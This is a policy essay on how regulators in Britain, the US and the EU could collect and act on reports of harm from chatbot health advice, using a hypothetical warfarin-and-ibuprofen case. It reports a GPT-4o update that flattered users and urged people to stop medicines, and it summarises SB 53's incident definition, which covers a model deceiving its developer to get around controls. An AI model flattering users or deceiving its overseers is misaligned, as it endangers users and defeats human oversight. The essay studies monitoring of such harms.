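Medical device reporting, unlike drug reporting, covers failures that hurt nobody. American device makers must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it caused no harm the first time. Under the same rule, a chatbot telling a man with crushing chest pain to go to bed could be reported even if he ignored the advice. Device regulators are also used to software that changes. According to a JAMA research letter cited by Healthcare Brew (2025), 60 AI-enabled devices had been involved in 182 recall events as of November 2024.

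A malfunction is a failure to do what the product is supposed to do. A device can be checked against its specification, but there is no agreed standard for a general-purpose chatbot's advice about chest pain. Without one, a company could dismiss almost any bad answer as normal behaviour, or it could have to report every factual mistake. Regulators could start with a short list of failures that nearly all doctors would recognise, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait.

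Aviation is a better model for near misses because its reporting system lets people learn from errors that didn't cause a crash. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. Gailmard and colleagues explain that reporting is voluntary, the published reports are anonymous, and reporters are protected from penalties such as the suspension of a flying certificate.

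Unlike pilots, lay users have no professional licence to lose, so immunity gives them little reason to report. They also often can't tell that an answer was dangerous. A pharmacist who stops a customer from following a chatbot's wrong dose can tell, as can a nurse whose patient nearly stayed at home on a chatbot's advice. A confidential scheme would suit these professionals, and also chatbot companies' staff, who may worry about their jobs. It would produce useful examples but not a rate of near misses, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

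Consumer product safety fits general-purpose chatbots better in another respect, because it covers injuries from products with no medical purpose. A company that sells toasters in the United States must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission has also long collected data from a statistical sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments, where coders read the records and note which products were involved in injuries. The sample lets the commission estimate national injury totals.

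This is probably the best model for counting acute injuries from AI advice, but the hospitals would have to ask patients whether they had used AI. Patients who fall off a ladder usually say so, but someone who waited too long with appendicitis may not mention ChatGPT.

A recall would also work differently. When a toaster catches fire, its maker has to find thousands of customers and persuade them to stop using theirs. A chatbot company can change the model for everyone within hours, but that doesn't help a woman who followed its advice last week and stopped taking her tablets. The company may still have users' conversations and email addresses, so it could search for other people who received the same advice and warn them before they come to harm.

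## Reporting channels and duties that exist today

Suppose a 61-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, hurts her back. She asks a general-purpose chatbot what to take for the pain but doesn't mention the warfarin. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. Six days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, because ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining and warfarin makes any bleeding worse. Without the chatbot, she would have asked her pharmacist, who would have checked what else she was taking and sold her paracetamol.

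When she gets home, she wants to report what happened. She could find a form in Britain, the United States or the European Union, but most of these forms are for medicines and medical devices. Only EU law might require the chatbot's maker to report her injury.

### The Yellow Card

In Britain she would probably use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. It accepts reports from patients, relatives and professionals about medicines and medical devices, including software and AI. She would have to decide which product to report.

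If she reports the ibuprofen, the scheme works as intended. Staff code her injury as a stomach bleed and add it to the totals that the MHRA publishes for each medicine. But the leaflets for both drugs already warn about bleeding, so the regulator learns almost nothing new from her report. Her report will include the chatbot only if she mentions it in her description of events, and the published totals don't include those descriptions.

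If she reports the chatbot, its intended use matters, because a chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose for it is unlikely to be a medical device. The MHRA could still read her report, and many similar reports might persuade it to reconsider whether the product is a device. Until then, the company has none of a device maker's duties. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had to report a serious incident within 15 days, a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within 2 days.

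The form has also failed for AI products that health services use every day. The Health Service Journal found that the form recognised only three of 23 registered suppliers of AI transcription tools, which write up doctors' consultations. A doctor who couldn't find the supplier might well have given up on making a report. The MHRA has since corrected the form.

Someone at the MHRA would also have to decide what went wrong. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of Britain's health professions, wants reports about AI devices to separate faults in the product from problems in its use, such as misunderstanding an output. That distinction suits a hospital tool, whose users have had training, but it is harder to apply to the woman with the ulcer. She did not mention the warfarin, which looks like a user's mistake, but a pharmacist would have asked about it, so the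 chatbot's failure to ask looks like a fault in the product. If staff had to choose one code, half might choose each. A form could avoid the problem by recording both that she did not mention the drug and that the chatbot did not ask.

### Whether anyone would send a report

The MHRA commissioned research on whether people who use apps and other digital tools for their mental health would notice harm and report it. In *Digital Mental Health Technology*, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) describe focus groups with 131 adults and 39 teenagers, and interviews with 30 professionals such as GPs, therapists and social workers. Nearly all the adults had a mental health condition, though about a quarter of them had no formal diagnosis.

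The researchers divide reporting into four stages. A person has to understand that the tool can cause harm, recognise that it may have harmed them or someone else, know where to report it, and feel confident and motivated enough to do so. People could drop out at every stage. Many participants saw no risk in the apps because they would stop using one that didn't work. Those who did see risks, such as a false diagnosis that keeps someone from seeking help, thought users would find them hard to spot in themselves. Few users had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, and nobody, including the health professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report harm from an app.

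Most users said they wouldn't report harm even if they suspected it. They didn't know how to, they expected it to make no difference, or they thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. If a professional had given them the app or recommended it, though, they would probably tell that person. Harm from general-purpose chatbots is therefore probably underreported, because people usually find those for themselves.

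The Yellow Card is particularly weak at motivating people to report. People complain partly to get something put right, and a Yellow Card brings the reporter no treatment, support or compensation. Humphreys and colleagues compare filing one to giving blood. The woman with the ulcer might want an apology or her lost wages, which a Yellow Card would not get her.

These findings come from discussions about what people would do, so they can't be used to estimate a reporting rate. Participants also talked about a broad range of digital tools, including sleep programmes and mood trackers. The barriers could be lower for a sudden physical injury. A doctor will tell the woman that ibuprofen caused her bleed, so she will get through the first two stages if she remembers where she got the idea to take it. But she would still have to know about the Yellow Card and think that it covers chatbots.

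Many clinicians who gave evidence to an official inquiry were also unaware that the Yellow Card scheme already applies to AI-enabled devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Respondents complained of underreporting and inconsistent reports, according to *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), from the health technology news site HTN. The number of Yellow Cards that mention AI would therefore be a poor guide to how often AI harms people.

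If the woman had died, a British coroner could have produced a much more useful record. A coroner whose investigation reveals a risk of further deaths must write to whoever could reduce it, which can include a technology company. The recipient has 56 days to reply, and the letters normally go online. However, the coroner would need to learn about the conversation, and most people injured by bad advice survive.

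### The National Commission

That inquiry was the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records.

MHRA's *Summary minutes* of the commissioners' December 2025 meeting list four topics for discussion, one of which was oversight, after release, of tools that companies offer directly to the public. The others included access to safety data and whether health care providers can monitor AI themselves. Provider monitoring matters here because a hospital can track how a device performs on its own patients, but no hospital tracks a tool on somebody's phone.

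HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the Commission's final recommendations, which include improving the Yellow Card scheme, more regular reports on how AI devices perform, a process for manufacturers to report when performance gets worse, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. The makers of many AI products register them themselves as Class I, the lowest-risk category of device. The Commission concluded that some of these products may need more scrutiny than self-registration before anyone uses them.

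Reports of worsening performance would be valuable for chatbots. Suppose an update makes a model less likely to ask about other medicines. The company could detect the change in its own tests within days, long before there were enough bleeding cases to show a pattern in Yellow Card reports. But a rule that covers only devices would not require the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to report the change.

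The recommendation on definitions may therefore matter most for the woman with the ulcer. The Commission wants an updated definition of a medical device that makes clearer when the rules cover software and AI. Even a clear definition could exclude her chatbot if it still depended mainly on what the maker claims. If the definition gave weight to how people use a product, the chatbot might be covered and the reporting deadlines would then apply. In 2027, the MHRA will start consulting on how to qualify and classify AI devices.

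The MHRA describes another recommendation that would let the public search for safety information about particular AI devices, including adverse incidents. It would build on the interactive profiles the agency already publishes for medicines. Someone choosing a symptom checker could then look up earlier incidents, though they would also need the number of users to interpret the incident counts.

The UK government still has to act on the recommendations it has accepted. *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), from the British charity Patient Safety Learning, reports that the MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices. A full plan with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of its AI Airlock test programme,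 and this phase will focus on monitoring AI devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) says the results will directly inform future MHRA guidance.

None of this changes what happens to a report the woman sends today. The government has shown that it takes monitoring seriously, but its scheduled work starts with devices, and her chatbot probably doesn't count as a device.

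### The FDA and consumer complaints

An American in her position could use MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary reporting programme, which has a form for consumers. As in Britain, the form is much better suited to reporting a problem with the ibuprofen than one with the chatbot.

The compulsory system covers device makers and hospitals. A maker that learns its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury generally has 30 days to tell the FDA, or five working days if it must act quickly to prevent substantial harm. A hospital must report a death that a device may have caused within ten working days, and must report a serious injury to the maker. If a faulty infusion pump had seriously injured the woman on the ward with a painkiller overdose, both the hospital and the pump's maker would have had to report it. The system doesn't require reports about the chatbot, because the FDA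 doesn't treat it as a device.

She could complain to a consumer protection agency instead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adds reports about companies to a database that other law enforcement agencies can search. It doesn't resolve individual complaints, and it publishes mainly totals by category, most of which concern fraud. A state attorney general's office may go further and ask the company to respond. If enough people complain about the same company, either could investigate. Both have shown interest in chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from chatbots that act as companions. Several states have since sued OpenAI.

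These agencies look for unlawful conduct, so their forms focus more on what a company promised or charged than on what happened to the customer's health. Someone who complains that an app told them to take ibuprofen might not mention that they take warfarin or spent four nights in hospital. A researcher searching the database would struggle to tell complaints involving serious injury from those of customers who were only annoyed.

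The Consumer Product Safety Commission runs a more open system, SaferProducts.gov, which publishes injury reports from the public alongside any reply from the manufacturer. But the site was built for products such as cots and heaters, and it is doubtful whether the agency's remit covers software that comes with no physical product.

### State AI laws

California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report safety incidents, but the laws' definitions exclude the woman's injury.

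California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results
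2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot gave the same bad advice about ibuprofen to 500 people on warfarin and 60 of them ended up in hospital, it still wouldn't count, because bad medical advice isn't on the list.

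Unusually, SB 53 lets both developers and members of the public send reports. The woman could use that route, but the office would have no reason to treat her ulcer as a critical safety incident. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

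These laws reasonably concentrate on catastrophes, since a state office that deals with earthquakes and wildfires would be poorly suited to handle thousands of reports about painkillers. But because AI companies now have to report "safety incidents", people may wrongly assume that somebody is counting injuries like this one.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, so it may cover some general-purpose chatbots. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred a user to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

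Like a count of incidents, the number of referrals can rise simply because a chatbot gains users or gets better at detecting distress. A company whose chatbot misses every sign of suicidal intent would report zero referrals. The figures would be much more useful if operators also had to report their number of users and the results of checks for missed cases, though they would still leave out physical injuries such as a bleeding ulcer.

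### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, the woman could report the ibuprofen to her national medicines agency, and her case would go into a European database whose totals are public. The EU's AI Act also contains a definition of harm that might cover the chatbot, which Britain and the United States both lack.

The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, and a bleeding ulcer that needs hospital treatment surely qualifies. "Indirectly" seems to cover advice that somebody reads and then follows.

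Whether anyone must report a serious incident depends on the kind of AI. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the models behind the leading chatbots are well above that. Makers of models in this group must track serious incidents and report relevant information to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

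A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A company should send its first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to health.

If the woman writes to the company, encloses her conversation and describes her hospital stay, there is a decent argument, based on the wording of the definition, that the company has 15 days to tell the AI Office. The company could reply that one person's ulcer isn't a systemic risk, meaning one with a large-scale effect on society, and the purpose of Article 55, which is to control such risks, supports that reply. It could also say that the ibuprofen caused the bleed and that she didn't mention the warfarin. Companies would have much less room to choose the reading that suits them if the AI Office published even a few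 anonymised examples of the reports it expects.

The duty also depends on the company finding out about a serious incident. The Act gives injured users no form for reporting one to the AI Office. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, but only about a breach of the Act, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily a breach.

Articles 72 and 73 set stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 72, a maker must collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life. Under Article 73, it must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, normally within 15 days, or 10 for a death. Whether a system is high-risk again depends on its intended purpose, so software meant to sort emergency patients by urgency is high-risk, but a chatbot that a patient happens to ask about urgency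 probably isn't.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as emergency triage software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Even then, makers of AI medical devices will report injuries under device law and will report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

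A new EU directive treats software as a product for which its maker can be liable, so she may be able to claim compensation if the product reached the market after 9 December 2026. A successful claim could lead to a public judgment, but only if the parties don't settle, and the judgment would come years later.

### Who has to report

The table lists the main legal duties, and its last column shows whether each would cover the woman's ulcer. Reports from patients are voluntary in all three places.

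| Who must report | What | To whom, and when | Can the public see it? | Her ulcer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK device makers | Serious incidents | MHRA, within 2 to 15 days | Safety notices, but not individual reports | No |
| US device makers | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA, usually within 30 days | Yes, with personal details removed | No |
| US hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries involving devices | FDA or the maker, within 10 working days | Mostly, once a report reaches the FDA | No |
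| Developers of the largest models, California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No |
| Developers of the largest models, New York (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | State Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Not individual reports | No |
| Companion chatbot operators, California (from July 2027) | Crisis referrals and safety procedures | Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly | Yes | No |
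| Makers of models with systemic risk, EU | Serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay | No | Arguably |
| Makers of high-risk AI, EU (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incidents | National authority, within 2 to 15 days | No | No |
| EU device makers | Serious incidents | National device authority, within 2 to 15 days | Safety notices, but not individual reports | No |

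## Designing an adverse event reporting system for AI advice

The woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin on a chatbot's suggestion can report it on any of several forms, but most have no place to record what the chatbot told her. A better system would collect that information, compare her case with others, and give someone the power to get the chatbot fixed.

### Six decisions

Gailmard and colleagues set out six decisions that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. They drew on studies of reporting in public health, transport and digital security, and compared 11 existing systems. The last column of the table applies their list to AI advice, with illustrative suggestions that go beyond their proposal.

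| Decision | What the designers must settle | A possible rule for AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Which events people must report, and which they may | Must: a death or hospital stay after someone followed the advice. May: anything else, including near misses |
| Contents and process | What a report includes and how people send it | The conversation, the version, what the user did and what happened, sent from inside the chatbot or through a public website |
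| Reporters | Who must report and who may | Companies must. Users, relatives and professionals may |
| Deadline | How soon a report is due | A short notice within 72 hours of learning about a severe event, and a full report within 15 days |
| Information sharing | Who receives the reports and how they use them | Full reports for regulators, anonymised ones for researchers and the public |
| Penalties and protections | What makes people comply | Fines for hiding severe events, and limited protection for companies that report them promptly |

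People who report harm from AI advice shouldn't have to work out whether their case concerns a medicine, a device or a consumer product. Gailmard and colleagues favour a central office that receives reports and passes them to the agency with the right expertise. They also want AI cases to go through existing systems where possible. A report about a medicine could then go to the medicines regulator, and one about bad pension advice to a financial regulator.

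The rules would need regular revision. California has amended its data breach law several times, for instance to cover biometric data. Gailmard and colleagues suggest writing expiry dates or scheduled reviews into the rules. All 11 systems they compared give the public at least some access to the data, which lets outside researchers check the regulator's conclusions.

### Severe events first

Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring companies to report a narrow set of severe events, while keeping reports of less serious harm voluntary. They argue that broad or ambiguous rules can discourage people from reporting, or bring in so many poor reports that an agency misses the real dangers. The FDA's Sentinel system also started with narrow criteria and expanded later.

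The compulsory tier would apply mainly to core AI developers, who know most about how their systems fail. Users could report voluntarily, as could businesses that build on the models.

Gailmard and colleagues list safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches as examples of severe incidents. To cover AI advice, the definition of a severe incident would have to include an injury to one person, but it could still be narrow, for instance by covering only deaths and hospital stays. Companies also shouldn't have to decide whether their chatbot caused an injury before reporting it, because they can nearly always find another possible cause.

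Gailmard and colleagues accept that any such system depends on people recognising an adverse event, and that reports are of little use for estimating the size of a risk without usage figures. The compulsory tier should therefore include regular counts of how many people ask each kind of question.

### Patterns that no single user can see

The woman can't tell whether the chatbot usually asks about other medicines and failed to this once, or never asks, but someone who reads 40 similar reports can. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a system that uses such reports. People report their own experiences with a particular AI product, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action.

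Many complaint systems don't pool reports to look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to them. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing them together. By contrast, staff who run the American vaccine reporting system look for reactions that are reported unusually often, and have discovered side effects that way.

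Social media can also serve as an unplanned reporting system. In April 2025, users posted examples of an updated GPT-4o flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts helped by showing how many people had noticed the same fault. But that fault affected almost all users and made funny screenshots. Social media is less likely to reveal a chatbot's failure to ask about warfarin, because the failure affects few people and the resulting answer looks sensible.

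A regulator with stable funding and the legal power to demand data looks like the best choice to run a reporting system for AI advice. A chatbot company has the logs and can fix a fault itself, but it can also ignore or hide what it finds. An outside group is more independent but has less data and often little money. Outside projects can also disappear, as did UberCheats, a browser extension for checking Uber's pay to its workers.

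### When to raise an alarm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that can be run every time a report arrives. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. It is designed to find groups of people who suffer more harm than others, but it could also compare versions of a chatbot.

Suppose a new version handles 20% of all conversations about medicines. The regulator wants to know whether that version accounts for more than 30% of the reports, one and a half times its share of use.

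One form of the test works like a bet. The regulator stakes an imaginary £1 on the new version. Each report about that version multiplies the stake by 1.7, and each report about any other version multiplies it by 0.7. If the new version's true share of reports is exactly 30%, the bet is fair:

0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1

The stake might still grow through luck, but the chance that it ever reaches £200 is at most 1 in 200. A regulator watching ten versions, each with its own stake, would therefore have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, however long it watched. An ordinary significance test doesn't offer this protection, because someone who repeats it after every report will eventually get a false alarm.

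If half the reports are about the new version, a typical pair of reports multiplies the stake by 1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19. The stake would pass £200 after about 60 reports. (Dai and colleagues also adjust the size of the bet as reports come in.)

The alarm shows that one version gets more than its share of reports, which may not mean that it does more harm. Dai and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this:

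relative risk ≥ β ÷ *b*

Here β is the factor in the test, 1.5 in this example, and *b* is the largest factor by which the version's ratio of reports to harms could exceed the average. If *b* is 1.25, harm is at least 1.2 times as common with the new version as on average. But if the new version has a more prominent report button and *b* is 2, the lower bound is 0.75, so the alarm is not evidence of extra harm.

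Dai and colleagues tried the method on old reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the form of the test and the factor they chose, and in every case by late April 2021. Studies published later confirmed the risk to young men. The result is encouraging, but doctors' case reports had already pointed to myocarditis, so the researchers knew which reaction to test.

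In a simulation based on mortgage applications, raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number of reports needed from 638 to more than 16,000. Because the test compares groups with one another, it would miss a fault that affected every version and every kind of user equally. A regulator would also need company data on who uses each version, just as the vaccine analysis needed data on who had been vaccinated.

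### Extending the Yellow Card

Britain could build on its Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA has already urged GP practices to report AI errors through it, according to Pulse Today's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. The request covers inaccuracies as well as adverse incidents, so the regulator wants to hear about hazards before they hurt anyone. But the request concerns tools that practices use, such as software that summarises appointments.

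*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether "AI psychosis" should become a recognised condition. It argues that recognition could allow regulators such as the MHRA to start logging mental health harms related to AI, much as they log the side effects of medicines. It also warns that the name assumes an unproven cause. A reporting form could avoid that problem by recording the delusions, the chatbot use and the dates of each, and leaving the cause to investigators.

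The MHRA could extend the scheme to chatbots in two ways. It could invite the public to report general-purpose chatbots on the AI form, whether or not they count as medical devices. Or it could add a question to the medicines form, such as "Did advice from an AI tool affect how you used this medicine?" The second change is much smaller and would have recorded the ibuprofen case, but it would miss a man who stayed at home with a heart attack and took no medicine.

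Neither change would help much while so few people know about the scheme. Hugh Harvey, founder of the health technology consultancy Hardian Health, told HSJ (2026) that the effort of reporting a device also puts people off. A link inside the chatbot would help with both problems.

### A specimen report

The author wrote the sample report below to show how each field deals with a weakness in the drug model. It records the ibuprofen case, with invented details.

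| Field | Entry | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Chatbot A, free phone app; version code filled in automatically | One brand name covers many changing models |
| Date of advice | 9 November 2026, 7.42pm | A company may replace a model before reports accumulate |
| Conversation | Attached. The user agrees to share it with the regulator and the company, but not to publish it | Advice has no standard dose, and each user gets a different answer |
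| Fault | The user did not mention warfarin. The chatbot did not ask about other medicines | Drug codes don't describe what is wrong with an answer |
| What the user did | Took ibuprofen for six days, as directed on the packet | Advice does nothing until someone acts on it |
| What she would have done otherwise | Asked her usual pharmacist | Nobody can withdraw advice and see whether the harm goes away |
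| Outcome | Bleeding stomach ulcer on 15 November; four nights in hospital; discharge letter attached | None: existing medical codes work well |
| Other advice received | None. She did not read the leaflet | A drug report lists other medicines but not other sources of advice |
| Reporter | The patient, after a hospital pharmacist asked where she got the idea | Doctors rarely suspect a chatbot |

The same form would work for the tenant whose chatbot gave her the wrong deadline. She would report an eviction order as the outcome and could attach it in place of a discharge letter.

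The entry about what she would have done without the AI's advice is the least reliable, because after a week like that she may feel sure she would have asked the pharmacist. An investigator could check whether she had asked the pharmacist before.

The reporting form should let people submit months of messages, because some harm develops slowly. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can gradually reinforce the same false belief. A report that quoted only the worst reply would leave out most of that process.

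### After an alarm

Suppose the test flags the new version's advice on painkillers. The regulator's staff would first read the reports, remove duplicates and check whether a news story had prompted people to submit reports. Outside researchers could help. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, an American partnership between academics and regulators that identified some drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone.

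The company should not run the investigation, but it would have to hand over:

- a log of what changed between the versions
- the results of its own safety tests
- the number of people who had asked each version about painkillers
- access to both versions, including any it has withdrawn

Investigators could then put the woman's question to each version 1,000 times. If 80% of the old version's answers included a question about other medicines, but only 30% of the new version's did, they would have found a serious fault without waiting for more cases of bleeding.

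*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a framework that combines safety certification, clearer responsibilities for companies and monitoring after release. Products would need certification based on what they can do, even if their makers sold them as wellness tools.

The framework's example is an imaginary mental health chatbot for people aged 13 to 25. After a critical event, its operator would suspend the feature involved within 24 hours if technically possible and notify regulators within 72 hours where the law required it. An independent board would look for the cause. Depending on the danger, the operator could end one conversation, disable one function or suspend the whole app, but it would have to keep crisis support available to users.

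These steps are sensible, though Liu and Liu acknowledge that parts of the framework are conceptual and untested. The framework also covers only chatbots built for health, and they say that extending its data rules to general-purpose chatbots would need separate analysis.

In the ibuprofen case, the company could tell the chatbot within hours to stop suggesting particular painkillers and send people to a pharmacist. It could then restore the previous version or train the new one to ask about other medicines. Restoring the old version might bring back faults that the new one had fixed, so the company should test both options. A chatbot that refused to discuss painkillers would generate fewer reports of bleeding, but someone who can't reach a pharmacist might guess the dose. The regulator should check the correction for new harms as well as for the old one.

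The company would also have to warn people who had already received the faulty advice.

### Recalls

Companies may not make such changes voluntarily. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes giving a regulator the power to recall companion bots. An unsafe bot would leave the market until its maker fixed it. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that manufacturers cooperate because regulators can force them to.

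A recall can leave the product in use. Carmakers already do some recalls by sending new software to connected cars under the regulator's supervision, and a chatbot company could update its chatbot the same way. Bernstein also regards proposed bans on children's use of companion bots as recalls, because a company could redesign the product and bring it back.

That approach makes sense when the design of the whole product is the problem. But withdrawing a general-purpose chatbot over one kind of dangerous advice would also take away its good advice. It would be better to order a correction to the painkiller advice by a certain date, with suspension as a last resort.

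Companies can't correct every model remotely. If a company has published a model's weights, people who downloaded them can keep running the faulty version on their own computers. Bernstein suggests that Apple and Google could remove unsafe apps from their American stores, which would help with foreign companies but not with downloaded models.

### Objections to reporting

A report button could overwhelm the regulator with trivial complaints. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users pressed it, the regulator would receive 300,000 reports a week, or nearly 16 million a year. The FDA's old databases together received about 6 million a year.

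Staff wouldn't need to read every report. Software could pick out those that mention a death, a hospital stay or a large financial loss. If these made up 1% of 300,000 weekly reports, staff would have 3,000 a week to read, plus a random sample of the rest to check what the software had missed. The regulator should still keep the trivial reports, because disproportionality analysis needs ordinary complaints for comparison.

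People could also send false reports on purpose. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews. The betting test is vulnerable to this because ten false reports in a row about the new version would push the £1 stake past £200.

Companies could make forgery harder by digitally signing every conversation that a user exports. A hostile group could still coax a chatbot into giving bad advice or invent a hospital stay, but the full conversation would usually show the coaxing, and staff could ask some reporters for medical records. As long as an alarm leads only to an investigation, the attackers would waste the regulator's time without getting a chatbot withdrawn.

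Privacy is a harder problem, because a conversation about back pain may also mention a divorce or a daughter's pregnancy. With voluntary reports, users can choose which conversation to share and remove what isn't relevant. Voluntary reporting also avoids the need to scan everything people type into a general-purpose chatbot to find the health questions, which Liu and Liu see as a risk.

Deleting conversations quickly protects privacy but destroys evidence. Liu and Liu propose letting a company keep an encrypted copy of some sensitive conversations for a short time, and for longer only if someone reports a possible adverse event. If a company applied that rule to all health advice and deleted copies after three days, it would delete its copy of the woman's conversation before her ulcer bled. Users should be able to keep their own signed copies.

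Companies will worry that every report could become evidence against them in court. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct. Liu and Liu would offer limited protection only to companies that had passed independent checks, and would combine it with compensation for injured users through insurance or a no-fault scheme.

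Companies should get some legal protection for reporting harm, because a company that fears its own reports will avoid looking for harm. The law could state that a report is not an admission of fault, as American device rules already do. But the protection should cover only the act of reporting. The woman with the ulcer should still be able to sue over the advice, and a company that hid her case should be worse off than one that reported it.

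Bernstein argues that the cost of monitoring is manageable because technology companies already collect data on how people use their products. This is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but less so for a two-person company with a medication app built on another company's model. Liu and Liu found no reliable figures for the cost of auditing and certifying health chatbots, and warn that heavy regulation could strengthen the largest companies. However, they list basic adverse event reporting among the cheaper safeguards.

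A small developer would rarely have a severe case to report. At the hypothetical rate of 200 harms per million users, an app with 20,000 users would harm four people. Regulators could excuse small companies from reporting regular statistics and give them a free reporting form, and the company behind the underlying model could supply the version details. But regulators should still require small companies to report deaths and hospital stays, because a small app may attract unusually vulnerable users.

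The hardest objection to answer is that many people will never learn that the advice was wrong. A woman told that her breast lump is harmless may find out a year later that she has cancer, and by then she may not remember asking a chatbot. A more convenient form won't help her report the advice. The chatbot could ask a few days later whether she had seen a doctor, and a clinic could ask every new cancer patient whether any advice had delayed their diagnosis.

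Once a regulator had confirmed a fault, the company could tell everyone who had received the faulty advice. Some of them would realise for the first time why they had become ill, and report it. Many of these reports would arrive at once, so the regulator should mark them as prompted by the warning and leave them out of the test it uses to detect new problems.
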